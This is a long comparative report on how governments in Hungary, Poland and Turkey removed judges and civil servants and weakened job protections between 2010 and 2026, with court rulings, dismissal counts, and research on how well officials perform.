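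In June 2016 the European court's Grand Chamber ruled that Hungary had ended Baka's term because of his public criticism, and had violated his freedom of expression and his right to go to court. It held that speaking on judicial reform was his duty as well as his right, according to *European Court*, a summary by the International Commission of Jurists, which took part in the case. By then his original term had been over for a year. After a 2014 ruling in his favor, the Kúria had said it did not need to act.

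The court's vice-president lost his post in the same reform, and Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld his removal. It reasoned that the reform had changed the job and that the vice-presidency was "a position of trust". Three Hungarian rights groups, HHC, HCLU and EKINT, argued that this ruling contradicted the Court's earlier decisions on officials with fixed terms. Treating the post as a position of trust is also hard to reconcile with judicial independence, because it makes a judge dependent on the government's trust.

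### Whether anyone had resisted

Baka resisted only by objecting in public, as his office required, and by using a legal power to challenge one law. The judgment records no instance in which he disobeyed a law or delayed applying it. The timing strongly suggests that his criticism provoked his removal, and the Grand Chamber reached the same conclusion.

The forced retirements are harder to classify. An age limit applies to critics and supporters alike, and parliament adopted it before most of Baka's criticism. But Fidesz politicians were already complaining about the judiciary, and in his April letter Baka rejected accusations that judges favored a political ideology. The government may have wanted to replace a group it distrusted or simply to fill many senior posts with its own choices, and the evidence is consistent with both motives.

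Resistance by ordinary officials cannot explain the law of July 2010, because they had hardly had time to resist the new government. The reasons recorded in the case law are that dismissal was too difficult and that the government wanted to carry out its program more easily, and they include no example of an official who had blocked anything. Fidesz had been in opposition for eight years, so it may well have expected obstruction from officials its opponents had hired or promoted. If so, the law was a very broad precaution against resistance.

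### The government elected in 2026

Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats, against 52 for Fidesz and its ally. Changing the constitution takes two thirds of the seats, or 133, so Magyar could also do it without help from other parties.

Magyar set out to remove Orbán's loyalists from the state. ntv's *Magyar will Staatsapparat von Orban-Loyalisten säubern* (2026) reports his demand in June as "Puppets must resign." He also speaks of a Fidesz "deep state" and compares it to the Sicilian Mafia, according to *La vendetta del partito Tisza* (2026) in the conservative magazine Mandiner. The magazine asked whether his plans amounted to a vendetta and a constitutional coup.

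On June 12 Magyar dismissed the heads of all four national security services (Haász, 2026, *Magyar Péter felmentette az összes nemzetbiztonsági vezetőt*) and more than 40 deputy state secretaries, senior managers who run policy areas inside ministries (Haász, 2026, *Több mint negyven helyettes államtitkárt menesztett Magyar Péter*). Two weeks later he dismissed 27 more deputy state secretaries, appointed 53 and kept 11 senior officials from Orbán's government (Domány, 2026, *Magyar Péter huszonhét helyettes államtitkárt felmentett, ötvenhármat kinevezett*).

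If the two lists do not overlap, they total about 70 dismissals in June. The government publishes such decisions in its official gazette, so this count is more reliable than any for 2010. But it covers only the top of the ministries, where a new prime minister would be expected to make changes, and not the staff below. The government reversed or amended some of its personnel decisions after criticism, according to RTL's *A Tisza-kormány több személyi döntése is vitát váltott ki az elmúlt hetekben* (2026).

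The most disputed removal was of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's party had put in office in 2024. The post is largely ceremonial, but the president can return bills to parliament or refer them to the Constitutional Court. Magyar asked Sulyok to resign, and Sulyok refused. Tisza then drafted a constitutional amendment to end his term immediately. The draft also restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges and strengthened the judiciary's self-government.

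The government argued that Fidesz had used long terms and loyal appointees to entrench itself, and that the amendment was a temporary step toward a new constitution approved by referendum. Sulyok told Politico that Magyar was abusing his majority more shamelessly than Orbán ever had, according to RTL's *Sulyok hivatala* (2026). Portfolio's *Erővel vinné át Magyar Péter Sulyok Tamás eltávolítását* (2026) described some of the changes as real improvements, but said the clause on Sulyok was hard to see as anything other than a rule aimed at one man, and warned about the precedent.

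Sulyok signed the amendment in July. On August 11 parliament voted 140 to six to elect András Baka as his replacement, with Fidesz boycotting. Baka told parliament that political change should not come through "revenge", as reported in ABC News' *Hungary’s Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026).

Baka thus took office through the method that had once removed him, a constitutional change that cut short a named person's fixed term. The government had punished Baka, a judge, for criticism while claiming to reorganize his court, whereas Sulyok held a political post and Magyar said openly that he wanted him gone and why. But neither removal was based on an independent body's finding of wrongdoing, and a future two-thirds majority could cite either case.

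Magyar's government has also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics saw as a tool for intimidating them, and suspended the news service of public television and radio. Press coverage of its first months contains no report of a change to the rules for dismissing ordinary officials. The government has replaced many of Orbán's appointees but seems to have kept the dismissal powers that his parliamentary majorities enacted.

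## Poland after 2015: ending senior posts by statute

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won a parliamentary majority in October 2015 but, unlike Fidesz in Hungary, lacked the two thirds needed to change the constitution, so it relied on ordinary statutes. PiS set a date on which an entire tier of senior jobs would end at once, whereas Hungary had let employers dismiss officials one at a time without giving reasons.

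### The amendment of December 30, 2015

PiS members of parliament introduced a bill to end open competition for senior civil service posts in ministries and other government offices. The Sejm, the lower house, sent it to committee on December 17, 2015, and the committee finished work on it five days later, according to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Administracji i Spraw Wewnętrznych* (2015). The Sejm passed the bill on December 30, six weeks after the new government took office. The vote was 233 to 190, and came after the Sejm had rejected every change the opposition proposed, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Sejm amends Civil Service Law* (2015).

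The *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o służbie cywilnej oraz niektórych innych ustaw* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2016) replaced competition with appointment for senior posts. A minister now appoints and dismisses the ministry's director general, its top career manager. The director general appoints and dismisses department heads and their deputies. Under the Labor Code, whoever appoints an official in this way can dismiss the official at any time, and the official cannot win reinstatement. This is close to at-will employment, and it gives the minister power over every department head through the director general.

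Parliament also dropped the experience requirements, so a person with no professional experience could become a director general. The post had previously required six years of work, including three as a manager in the public sector. Career officials who accepted a senior appointment took unpaid leave from their old jobs and could return to a suitable post afterward, so they risked less than people hired from outside.

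The act took effect on January 23, 2016, and the employment of people already in senior posts lapsed 30 days later unless their employer offered them new terms and they accepted. Employers could also dismiss them with notice before then. Nobody had to give a reason or assess anyone's work, and those who left received the severance pay due to staff whose office closes. The act exempted nominated civil servants, who have lifelong tenure after passing a state examination or graduating from the national school of public administration, as KSAP's *The civil service in Poland* explains.

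The usual figure of about 1,600 posts is sound, since the equivalent of 1,582 full-time staff worked in them in 2014. The posts included those of regional veterinary officers, whose link to government policy is hard to see, but not those of tax office heads, who still had to win competitions. The figure counts posts, though it is often misread as the number of dismissals. Fewer than 1,600 people could lose their jobs through the deadline, because some had tenure, and employers could keep any of the others by offering them new terms. It is uncertain how many left.

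Kopińska (2018), in *Stanowiska publiczne jako łup polityczny*, a report for the Batory Foundation, a Polish pro-democracy group, found that PiS replaced the people in leading administrative posts and at the largest state companies within half a year. The best numbers are for the companies. *Rzeczpospolita*, a national newspaper, found that PiS had replaced the heads of all but one of the 32 largest in five months. The four previous governments in the comparison had replaced between 20 and 56 percent in their first six months. Company heads are not civil servants, but Kopińska shows that PiS used similar methods for both, and also in prosecutors' offices, courts and regional environmental funds.

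### The case for appointment

The bill's sponsors wrote in their justification that appointment would make hiring more flexible for posts "especially connected" with carrying out government policy, and that competitions took too long and left posts empty. The passage, quoted in *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (Bodnar 2016), contains no example of an official who had obstructed a minister. The phrase about policy resembles the American phrase about policy-influencing positions, but PiS applied it to an entire rank without reviewing what each person did.

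In public, PiS politicians also argued that competitions had been for show and had entrenched people chosen by the previous coalition, led by Donald Tusk's party, Civic Platform (PO). This argument has some historical support. PiS had practically abolished the civil service when it was first in power, from 2005 to 2007, letting politicians choose senior officials from a "state staffing pool" almost without limits. In Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspert* (2026), the sociologist Grzegorz Makowski said that Tusk's coalition then restored competitions, but only after using the pool's rules to fill the top posts itself, and that the later competitions often fell short in practice.

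The state audit office judged the system more favorably. In 2012 it found that offices were applying the new rules correctly, despite some failings, and that these rules served open recruitment better than the old ones. Makowski and the auditors could both be right, because such an audit may miss a competition that managers have arranged around a favorite. But if the competitions were unfair, the obvious remedy was to make them fair. PiS instead let ministers and their appointees choose freely, which suggests that it objected mainly to who held the posts.

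### Objections at home and in Brussels

On February 1, 2016, Adam Bodnar, Poland's ombudsman (formally the Commissioner for Human Rights), asked the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down the new rules. The constitution gives citizens access to public service on equal terms and requires a professional, impartial and politically neutral civil service. Bodnar argued that filling senior posts by appointment violated both principles. Citizens had also lost the right to know which senior posts were vacant, so only people with inside information could seek them.

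Bodnar also argued that officials who could be dismissed at any moment became "hostages" of whoever was in power. *The Commissioner referred the amendments in the civil service act*, the English summary from the Commissioner for Human Rights, describes them as completely dependent on the person who appointed them. The Supreme Court's research office agreed that appointment to such posts contradicted the idea of a neutral and stable service. Neither Bodnar nor the research office had evidence yet of how the new appointees would behave.

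Bodnar's most concrete objection was to the 30-day deadline. Officials who had won their posts under the old rules could lose them because nobody made them an offer, even if nobody had judged their work poor. The act contained no criteria for making offers, so outsiders cannot tell whether an office removed someone as a suspected opponent, as a weak manager, or because a minister had promised the job to a friend.

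His challenge did not remove the law. PiS was taking control of the Constitutional Tribunal during the same months. Three years later, Makowski (2019), in *Dla państwa i obywateli*, still considered the amended act unconstitutional on many points. The European Commission, the EU's executive, mentioned the civil service law in its July 2016 recommendation on Poland only as one of several sensitive laws that the weakened Tribunal could not properly review. EU law has no general rule on how a member state must choose its department heads, but the EU treaties require national courts, which also apply EU law, to be independent.

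### The Supreme Court judges

In December 2017, PiS passed a law that lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. It applied to judges already in office and took effect in April 2018. According to the European Commission, 27 of the court's 72 judges risked being forced to retire. One was the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, although the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until 2020.

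A judge who wanted to stay past 65 could ask Poland's president for a three-year extension, and later for a second. The president did not have to follow any criteria or give reasons, and a judge he turned down could not appeal. This gave judges nearing 65 a reason to avoid displeasing him, so the law could influence judges as well as remove them.

Affected judges had to retire on July 4, 2018. Gersdorf kept coming to work, saying the constitution protected her term. The Commission sued in October, and on October 19 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the retirements and let the judges return while it considered the case. Gersdorf called them back within days. In November, the Polish parliament passed a law restoring them to their posts.

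Poland then said the dispute was over, but the Court of Justice still gave its judgment on June 24, 2019, in case C-619/18. The government mainly argued that it was bringing judges into line with the general retirement age and improving the Supreme Court's age balance, much as Hungary had argued in 2012. This time the Court of Justice ruled on judicial independence instead of age discrimination. It had serious doubts about the stated aims, partly because the law's explanatory text suggested a wish to sideline a particular group of judges. The president's unrestricted power to grant extensions strengthened those doubts. The Court of Justice held that Poland had broken the rule against removing judges early, and that the extensions separately violated judicial independence.

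The interim order mattered more to the judges than the final ruling did, because it came three and a half months after they had to leave, when most could go back to their offices. Gersdorf served until her term ended in April 2020. President Andrzej Duda then chose her successor from among judges appointed under PiS's new rules. The government's allies thus gained the leadership of the court less than two years later than PiS had planned.

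### Discipline for applying EU law

Those appointment rules led to a second conflict. The National Council of the Judiciary (KRS) nominates Poland's judges. Judges chose the council's 15 judicial members until December 2017, when PiS gave that choice to the Sejm. The new council then nominated the members of the Supreme Court's new Disciplinary Chamber, which could punish and suspend judges.

On November 19, 2019, the EU court ruled that Polish courts had to check whether bodies like this chamber were independent. The next day, Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, was hearing an appeal from a decision by a judge the new KRS had nominated. He ordered the Sejm's staff to hand over the lists of judges who had supported candidates for the KRS. The justice minister ended his secondment to the higher court where he was hearing the case. In February 2020, the Disciplinary Chamber suspended him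 and cut his salary by 40 percent. He did not return to work until 2022.

Meanwhile, a law of December 20, 2019, which critics called the "muzzle law", made it a disciplinary offense for any judge to question the validity of another judge's appointment, and barred courts from examining it. The government argued that cases would fall into chaos if judges could refuse to recognize one another. That was a real risk, since thousands of rulings depended on the new appointments. But the EU court had told Polish judges to check these appointments, so a judge could not obey both the court and the new law. Whether Juszczyszyn was resisting the law or applying it depended on whether EU or Polish law took precedence, and the body that punished him had an interest in the answer.

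In July 2021 the EU court ruled that the disciplinary system violated EU law. Poland kept the chamber running despite an order to suspend it, and that October the court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day. Parliament abolished the chamber in July 2022 and set up another in its place. The court halved the penalty in April 2023, after Poland had made some changes, and in June it found the main provisions of the muzzle law unlawful. Outside courts had taken about three months to help the retired judges, who wanted only to resume their old jobs, but they took years to affect the disciplinary system because PiS had built it into new institutions.

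### Tusk's government and the media chiefs

PiS lost its majority in the election of October 2023, and Tusk became prime minister again that December. He had promised to restore the rule of law, but PiS appointees held posts protected by laws the party had passed. His coalition also lacked the three fifths of the Sejm needed to override a presidential veto. Duda, a PiS ally, was president until August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had the party's support.

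The first clash was over public media, which had served as a mouthpiece for PiS. The National Media Council, which PiS had created in 2016 and still controlled, had the power to dismiss their heads. On December 19, 2023, the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, bypassed the council and dismissed the heads of public television, public radio and the Polish Press Agency under company law, which allowed the state, as sole owner, to change the boards.

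PiS and Duda called this illegal. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had often criticized PiS, also had serious doubts about the method. The government cited a 2016 Constitutional Tribunal ruling that PiS had unconstitutionally excluded the constitutional broadcasting regulator from these appointments. The ruling was a good reason to doubt the council's powers, but it did not clearly transfer them to a minister. Duda vetoed a spending bill that included 3 billion zloty for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting the three companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them while they kept broadcasting.

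Bodnar, the former ombudsman, was now justice minister. In January 2024 he removed the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, without seeking the president's written consent, which the law required for dismissal. He said Barski had never validly held the post because he had returned from retirement in 2022 under a provision that had already expired. That September, three Supreme Court judges ruled that Barski's appointment was valid. The government ignored the ruling because the judges owed their own appointments to the KRS that PiS had reshaped.

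Bodnar's legal argument may have been correct, but his treatment of Barski was open to a complaint similar to one he had made himself as ombudsman. He had objected to the 2015 amendment because officials lost their jobs by operation of law and not through a reasoned decision about their work. Bodnar did, however, give a legal reason specific to Barski, which the 2015 act did not require for any of the officials it removed. Barski also ran the prosecution service, a far more political post than that of a regional veterinary officer.

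### What the presidents blocked

When the government tried to replace more than 50 ambassadors in 2024, Duda refused to sign their recall, so the foreign ministry sent diplomats of lower formal rank to run many of the embassies. He also sent bills reforming the KRS and the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal for review, which stopped them from taking effect.

Nawrocki vetoed a later attempt to change how the KRS's 15 judicial members are chosen. All of Poland's judges would have elected them in direct, secret votes run by the National Electoral Commission, according to Polskie Radio. He said the change could lead to challenges to judges' status and reopen rulings in "millions of cases", and he objected to involving the electoral commission. PiS had defended the muzzle law with a similar argument about legal certainty. The veto left the choice with the Sejm, preserving the political control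 that PiS had introduced, but Tusk's coalition, rather than PiS, held the majority there.

### Competitions in late 2026

Tusk's ministers needed no such confrontation in the civil service, because the 2015 amendment let them dismiss directors general at any time and choose successors without a competition. They inherited this power in December 2023, but the government did not formally begin work on a bill to give it up until April 21, 2026, according to *Newsletter 16/2026* (2026), a bulletin of the trade union Solidarność.

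More than 80 institutions, unions and individuals commented on the first draft, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Konkursy mają odpolitycznić urzędy. Krytycy ostrzegają przed nowymi problemami* (2026). The draft would bring back open competitions for senior posts, but it would also let an office simply "indicate" a serving member of the civil service for such a post. Another clause would allow people to transfer into the service from elsewhere in public administration. The Sprawne Państwo Foundation warned that someone could combine the two provisions by transferring a longtime associate from local government and then promoting that person to director. A customs officers' union said that filling posts by indication would make the promise of competitions a fiction.

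Jowanka Jakubek-Lalik, who teaches civil service law at the University of Warsaw, was more favorable. In Rzeczpospolita's *Szefem służby cywilnej miał być urzędnik mianowany* (2026), she called the bill an important step and said internal promotion need not be worse than a competition if the criteria are clear and the candidates are really tested. The head of the civil service has promised a test of management skills before such promotions. Makowski, in his interview with Rzeczpospolita, welcomed the test but saw no reason good internal candidates could not compete with everyone else. He also warned that offices can evade competitions by naming acting directors or manipulating the selection panels.

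At the end of August 2026, competitions had not returned. Radwan (2026) reported in *Roczna umowa zamiast elastycznego zatrudnienia. Jak zmieni się praca w służbie cywilnej* that the government was redrafting the bill, which then had to go through another round of consultation between ministries. After that, it still needed approval from a cabinet committee, the full government and parliament, followed by Nawrocki's signature. Even if the bill passed quickly, there would be little time for any competition before the end of the year.

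Tusk's government waited more than two years to start restoring one clause of the old law. Presidential vetoes don't explain the delay, because no bill had reached a president. Makowski warned in 2019 against answering the PiS amendment with another sudden overhaul, since each one unsettles the service again. That is a reasonable argument for going slowly on a wholly new law, but it doesn't explain the delay in restoring a single clause. Tusk's previous coalition had also filled the top posts before it restored competitions. A government that delays in this way can leave its own appointees in place when the stricter rules begin.

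## Turkey after 2016: dismissal by emergency decree

In December 2013, Turkish police and prosecutors opened a corruption inquiry into people close to government ministers. The government responded by reassigning thousands of police officers. It blamed the inquiry on a "parallel state" of officials who secretly followed Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric in the United States whose supporters ran schools, charities and businesses.

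The government came to regard the inquiry as the Gülenists' first coup attempt. It disciplined or transferred many civil servants, military officers and judges it suspected of sympathizing with Gülen, and began closing parts of his network, such as Bank Asya and the newspaper *Zaman*. It later said these steps had achieved little because Gülenists inside the state had quietly obstructed them. This account comes from the *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organization to which Turkey belongs, on constitutional law.

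Investigating ministers is part of a prosecutor's job, so the inquiry did not prove disloyalty. But the government had other grounds for suspicion. It accused Gülenists of rigging entrance exams for state jobs and of fabricating evidence in two mass trials of their opponents, known as Ergenekon and Balyoz. The investigators of 2013 may have been loyal to Gülen and still have found real corruption, and moving them to other posts did not establish whether the corruption was real.

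### The coup attempt

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the army tried to overthrow the government. The plotters controlled more than 8,000 military personnel, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). They bombarded parliament and the presidential compound, took the chief of the general staff hostage and fired on demonstrators. By the government's count, they used about 70 aircraft and 246 armored vehicles, and the violence killed more than 250 people and injured more than 2,000.

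The government blamed Gülen's network the next day, and Gülen denied any role. The Venice Commission did not try to settle the dispute, but it assumed for its legal analysis that Gülen's supporters were at least part of the group behind the coup attempt. It had no doubt that Turkey had faced "a dangerous armed conspiracy" and had good reason to declare a state of emergency. The coup attempt was far more serious than anything American, Hungarian or Polish officials did.

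The state of emergency lasted from July 21, 2016, to July 18, 2018. It allowed the cabinet, chaired by President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to issue decrees with the force of law before parliament voted on them, and the cabinet issued 37.

### A name in an annex

Decree 672 of September 1, 2016, was one of several that dismissed people by name. It covered anyone with "membership of, affiliation, link or connection with" groups that the National Security Council considered a threat. The cabinet listed the names in annexes, one for the public service in general and others for the police, the gendarmerie and the coast guard.

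A teacher on the list lost her job without a hearing, and nobody had to notify her or tell her what she had done. She could never work in the public service again, directly or indirectly, even if no court had convicted her. Officials cancelled her passport, and if she lived in state housing, she had 15 days to leave. She also lost any gun or pilot's license and could not work for a private security company. Under another decree issued the same day, the interior ministry could cancel her husband's passport too. Turkey's own translation of these rules appears in the Venice Commission's *Emergency Decree Laws of July* (2016).

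Other people lost their jobs under Decree 667, issued in July, which told ministries and other public bodies to dismiss suspected staff themselves. Those employees could sue, but the government held that people named in a decree's annex could not, because the decree that removed them was legislation. The Venice Commission could not see why the government listed some officials in annexes and left others to be dismissed by their employers, a choice that in practice determined who could go to court.

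Decree 667 also protected the officials who carried it out from legal liability. The government said this would reassure staff who had to depart from normal rules, and that staff would still be liable for personal crimes. But the protection also meant that an official who wrongly named a colleague faced little risk.

The official count of people who lost public service jobs is 125,678, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Report on state of emergency moves released* (2019). The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group, puts the total at over 130,000 in *ECtHR rules rights violated in first purge case from Turkey*, including 4,156 judges and prosecutors and 20,610 members of the armed forces. Judicial bodies dismissed the judges and prosecutors separately, so the official count may leave them out. Adding them would close most of the gap between the two totals.

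### What counted as a link

By December 2016, the government had not officially published its criteria. Turkish officials told the Venice Commission that they looked for a combination of signs, such as using the encrypted messaging app ByLock, paying money into Bank Asya or belonging to a trade union linked to Gülen. They could also consider whether someone had lived in one of the network's student dormitories, sent children to its schools or subscribed to its periodicals. Some information came from neighbors and colleagues.

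These signs differ greatly in strength. Turkish courts held that ByLock was designed only for the network's members, and if they were right, using it was significant evidence. An account at a licensed bank or membership in a lawful union is much weaker evidence of anyone's loyalty.

The date of a person's contact with the network also mattered, because state bodies had worked with Gülen's organizations for years. The authorities said the network's criminal nature should have been obvious from December 2013, but the National Security Council did not clearly describe "parallel structures" as a threat until October 2014. The Venice Commission thought thousands of people must have dealt with the network without knowing about its hidden side. It recommended that Turkey dismiss people only for "meaningful" connections that cast serious doubt on their loyalty to the democratic order.

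In August 2016, Turkey's Constitutional Court dismissed two of its own members without citing any evidence against them. It reasoned that Decree 667 only required a majority of the court to be convinced that they had a link to the network. Later that month, the council that oversees judges and prosecutors dismissed several thousand of them in one decision. The decision described the network's methods and crimes over 60 pages but cited no evidence against the individuals on the attached list.

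Hungary's rule on loss of confidence at least required superiors to give reasons. In its purge, Turkey dismissed public employees on suspicion, which at-will employment also allows, and imposed penalties on them that lasted for life.

### A teacher before the Inquiry Commission

The Venice Commission accepted that the courts might be unable to hear so many cases at once. It supported a special body that would examine the evidence on each person and give reasons for its decisions, which courts could review. In 2017 the government set up the Inquiry Commission on the State of Emergency Measures.

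A teacher dismissed by Decree 672 had waited almost nine months when the Inquiry Commission took office on May 22, 2017, and almost 16 months when it issued its first decisions that December. The news site bianet reported that the seven-member commission had received 126,300 applications by the end of 2019, and that 28,000 people were still waiting for a decision.

According to The Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Comprehensive Report on Turkey's Inquiry Commission on State of Emergency Measures* (2019), the Inquiry Commission relied mainly on intelligence, confidential witnesses and unverifiable information from people's "social circles", none of which applicants could challenge. The commission rejected the application of a woman named Bozkurt because of investigations into her protests to get her job back, according to bianet's *State of Emergency Commission*. The protests took place after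 her dismissal, so they cannot have been the reason for it.

The Inquiry Commission granted few applications, though its record improved with time:

| Decisions up to | Granted | Rejected | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 6,700 | 77,600 | 8% |
| End of 2019 | 9,600 | 88,700 | 10% |
| July 2020 | 12,200 | 96,000 | 11% |
| A later annual report | 16,000 | 104,000 | 13% |

The July 2020 figures come from the newspaper Daily Sabah, and the last row comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *Some 95 percent of OHAL applications concluded*. All the totals include some appeals over matters such as closed institutions and cancelled scholarships. At the time of the last report, 6,080 applications were still undecided. Even if the Inquiry Commission had granted all of them, fewer than 18 percent of applicants would have succeeded.

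The table also shows that the Inquiry Commission granted about a quarter of the applications it decided after August 2019, compared with 8 percent of those it decided before. It may have started with the people it thought most clearly linked to the network, or waited for criminal courts to acquit others. In either case, many of the applicants with the best claims waited longest.

### What the courts in Strasbourg and Ankara examined

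Hamit Pişkin worked as an expert at a public development agency in Ankara. On July 26, 2016, 11 days after the coup attempt, the agency's board decided to dismiss him and five colleagues under Decree 667. His notice cited the decree and gave no other reason. He denied any link to Gülen and asked the labor court to find out what the agency's suspicion was based on. By his account, the agency replied that it did not need evidence.

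The labor court heard two of Pişkin's witnesses and ruled against him the same day. It checked only that the board had the power to dismiss him and that the decree provided a legal basis. Two higher courts upheld the ruling, and the Constitutional Court rejected his complaint without analyzing the facts.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the government argued that anyone who joined a terrorist organization should expect to lose an employer's trust. It also argued that the emergency justified dismissing Pişkin without a hearing, and that he had been able to make his case in several courts afterward. The European court accepted much of this, agreeing that public employees owe the state loyalty and that the crisis could justify a simplified procedure, as long as courts then reviewed the result properly.

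The Turkish courts never asked whether the agency had any facts to support its suspicion, so the European court found violations of Pişkin's rights to a fair trial and to respect for his private life. It cited its earlier ruling for K.M.C. against Hungary. Unlike her, Pişkin had sued, but he went through four Turkish courts and still did not learn why the agency had dismissed him.

He received €4,000, but the European court rejected his claim for about €50,900 in lost pay. It said Turkey could put things right by reopening his case. The court later found a similar failure of review in the case of Mehmet Kandemir, who was dismissed by a state research body (Turkish Minute, *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal*).

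Some critics think the Pişkin ruling did not go far enough. The European court treated his dismissal as an employment matter, so the stronger protections for people facing criminal charges did not apply. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2021), Kaplankaya, a former Turkish diplomat, faults both this classification and the finding that the dismissal had a sufficient basis in law. A lifelong bar from public service looks more like a punishment than the end of a contract. Five Turkish legal scholars have also concluded that the dismissals were punitive in effect, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup dismissals amounted to punishment without due process, legal scholars say* (2026).

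Yüksel Yalçınkaya lost his teaching job under Decree 672, as Turkut explains in *‘Article 7’ Shockwaves, ByLock and Beyond* (2023). A court then convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organization. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock, but the court also used his Bank Asya account and his membership in a union and an association as evidence.

On September 26, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Yalçınkaya on three points in its *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The judges found by 11 to 6 that Turkey had stretched the offense beyond what the law allowed, because its courts treated ByLock users almost automatically as members without establishing the intent that the crime required. They found by 16 to 1 that his trial was unfair, partly because he could not examine the raw data from the app. They found unanimously that using his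 union membership against him had violated his freedom of association.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) describes the problem as systemic and says about 8,500 similar applications were pending. More could follow, since the authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*. Justice Minister Yılmaz Tunç replied that Turkish courts at every level had found the evidence sufficient, Hürriyet Daily News' *Justice minister slams ECHR ruling on FETÖ conviction* reports. His answer is weak because the European court was objecting to an approach that the Turkish courts shared.

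Yalçınkaya's case concerned his conviction, not his dismissal, and the Venice Commission had accepted that a weaker link could justify dismissing an official than would be needed to convict one. But the government used the same signs to justify both. If union membership is poor support for a conviction, it is also a questionable reason to dismiss a teacher.

### How far the dismissals went beyond the plotters

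The official total of dismissals is more than 15 times the number of military personnel the plotters controlled on the night of the coup attempt. The government dismissed more than twice that number from the armed forces alone. These comparisons are rough, because civilians may have helped plan the attempt and some soldiers may not have known they were part of it, but they suggest that most of the people dismissed took no part.

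The government could answer that if a secret network had infiltrated the state, members who stayed at home on July 15 might join the next coup attempt, so dismissals should not depend on participation. This argument is strong for army officers, police and judges, who hold weapons or great legal power, but weaker for teachers and hospital doctors. The Venice Commission accepted that Turkey may have needed to remove a very limited number of people in sensitive posts immediately. It said Turkey should have suspended them first and then given each a fair process.

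The speed of the dismissals is another reason to doubt that anyone examined each case carefully. The cabinet issued its first list of military personnel on July 25, 10 days after the coup attempt, and a long list of civil servants followed in mid-August. The government said it had assessed every person separately, but the Venice Commission did not believe it could have considered tens of thousands of cases thoroughly in a few weeks. The government may instead have drawn on lists it had compiled since 2013, in which case many people lost their jobs over suspicions that predated the coup attempt.

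Some of the dismissals concerned a different conflict. The government blamed the coup attempt on Gülen's network, but the Venice Commission noted that a considerable number of those dismissed were alleged sympathizers of the PKK, an armed Kurdish group. In a later judgment, the European Court of Human Rights dealt with municipal workers dismissed under Decree 667 for this reason. The case file includes allegations that the PKK had received municipal money and used municipal vehicles in bomb attacks.

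The Inquiry Commission granted about 16,000 applications, nearly all of them probably about dismissals, and the government had already reinstated thousands of other officials who objected early on. These reversals give a minimum for the number of mistakes. The true number is probably much higher, since the Commission seldom let people contest the evidence. Nobody can say how many of the other dismissed officials were secret members of the network, because the state never had to prove it person by person.

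### After the emergency

In July 2018, days after the state of emergency ended, parliament passed a law that let public bodies keep dismissing staff for suspected links for three more years. The Turkey Human Rights Litigation Support Project, Amnesty International and ICJ argued in their *Joint Rule 9.2 submission* (2022) that Turkey had in effect made its emergency powers permanent by writing them into ordinary law.

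Turkish courts have since corrected some individual cases. In September 2026, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the reinstatement of Serdar Değirmencioğlu, a professor dismissed by decree, according to Haberler's *Danıştay, KHK ile ihraç edilen akademisyenin işe iadesini onadı* (2026). The court also held that Decree 672 could not dismiss someone who had no public job when it took effect, as the civil service news site Memurlar.Net reported in *Görevde bulunmayan memurun OHAL KHK'sı ile atılması hukuka aykırı bulundu*. The presence of such a person on a dismissal list suggests that nobody had checked the names closely.

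The Constitutional Court, which had rejected Pişkin's complaint in 2018, found in favor of a teacher whose work permit the authorities had cancelled under Decree 667, and sent the case back for a new trial. The teacher got the permit back through the courts but had lost about three years of work, according to the same site's *AYM*.

A criminal acquittal does not guarantee a return to work, because the state needs less evidence to dismiss someone than to convict them. *Hükmün ötesinde bir mağduriyet* (bianet, 2026) complains that one part of the state can still treat people as guilty after another has acquitted them. *Call for Justice from the Decree-Law (KHK) Platforms* (Liberal TR Haber, 2026) reports that in November 2026, more than ten years after the first lists, groups of dismissed workers were still asking the government to annul the decrees and reinstate them.

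## What happens to government work when protections are removed

Governments that weaken job protections usually promise more obedience (officials carrying out lawful policies they dislike). Critics usually warn about competence (how well officials do their work) and candor (whether they object to bad plans and report wrongdoing). A government can gain one of these and lose another, since an official who fears dismissal may follow every instruction but keep quiet about a mistake. Most research measures competence, because overspending and test scores are easier to measure than whether officials kept quiet.

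It is hard to tell how the dismissals in Hungary, Poland and Turkey affected government work, because those governments also merged ministries, changed hiring rules or imposed emergency rule at about the same time. Researchers get clearer answers where they can compare the same officials under different leaders, or similar towns with different election results.

### Officials who serve the other party's president

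The best evidence for increasing political control comes from federal purchasing. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched US personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose suppliers for services and construction work and oversee the contracts.

They compared each officer's contracts under a president of her own party with her contracts under a president of the other party. This rules out the explanation that, say, Democrats handle harder contracts than Republicans. Their main measure was the cost overrun, which is how much the final cost exceeds the initial cost, as a share of the initial cost.

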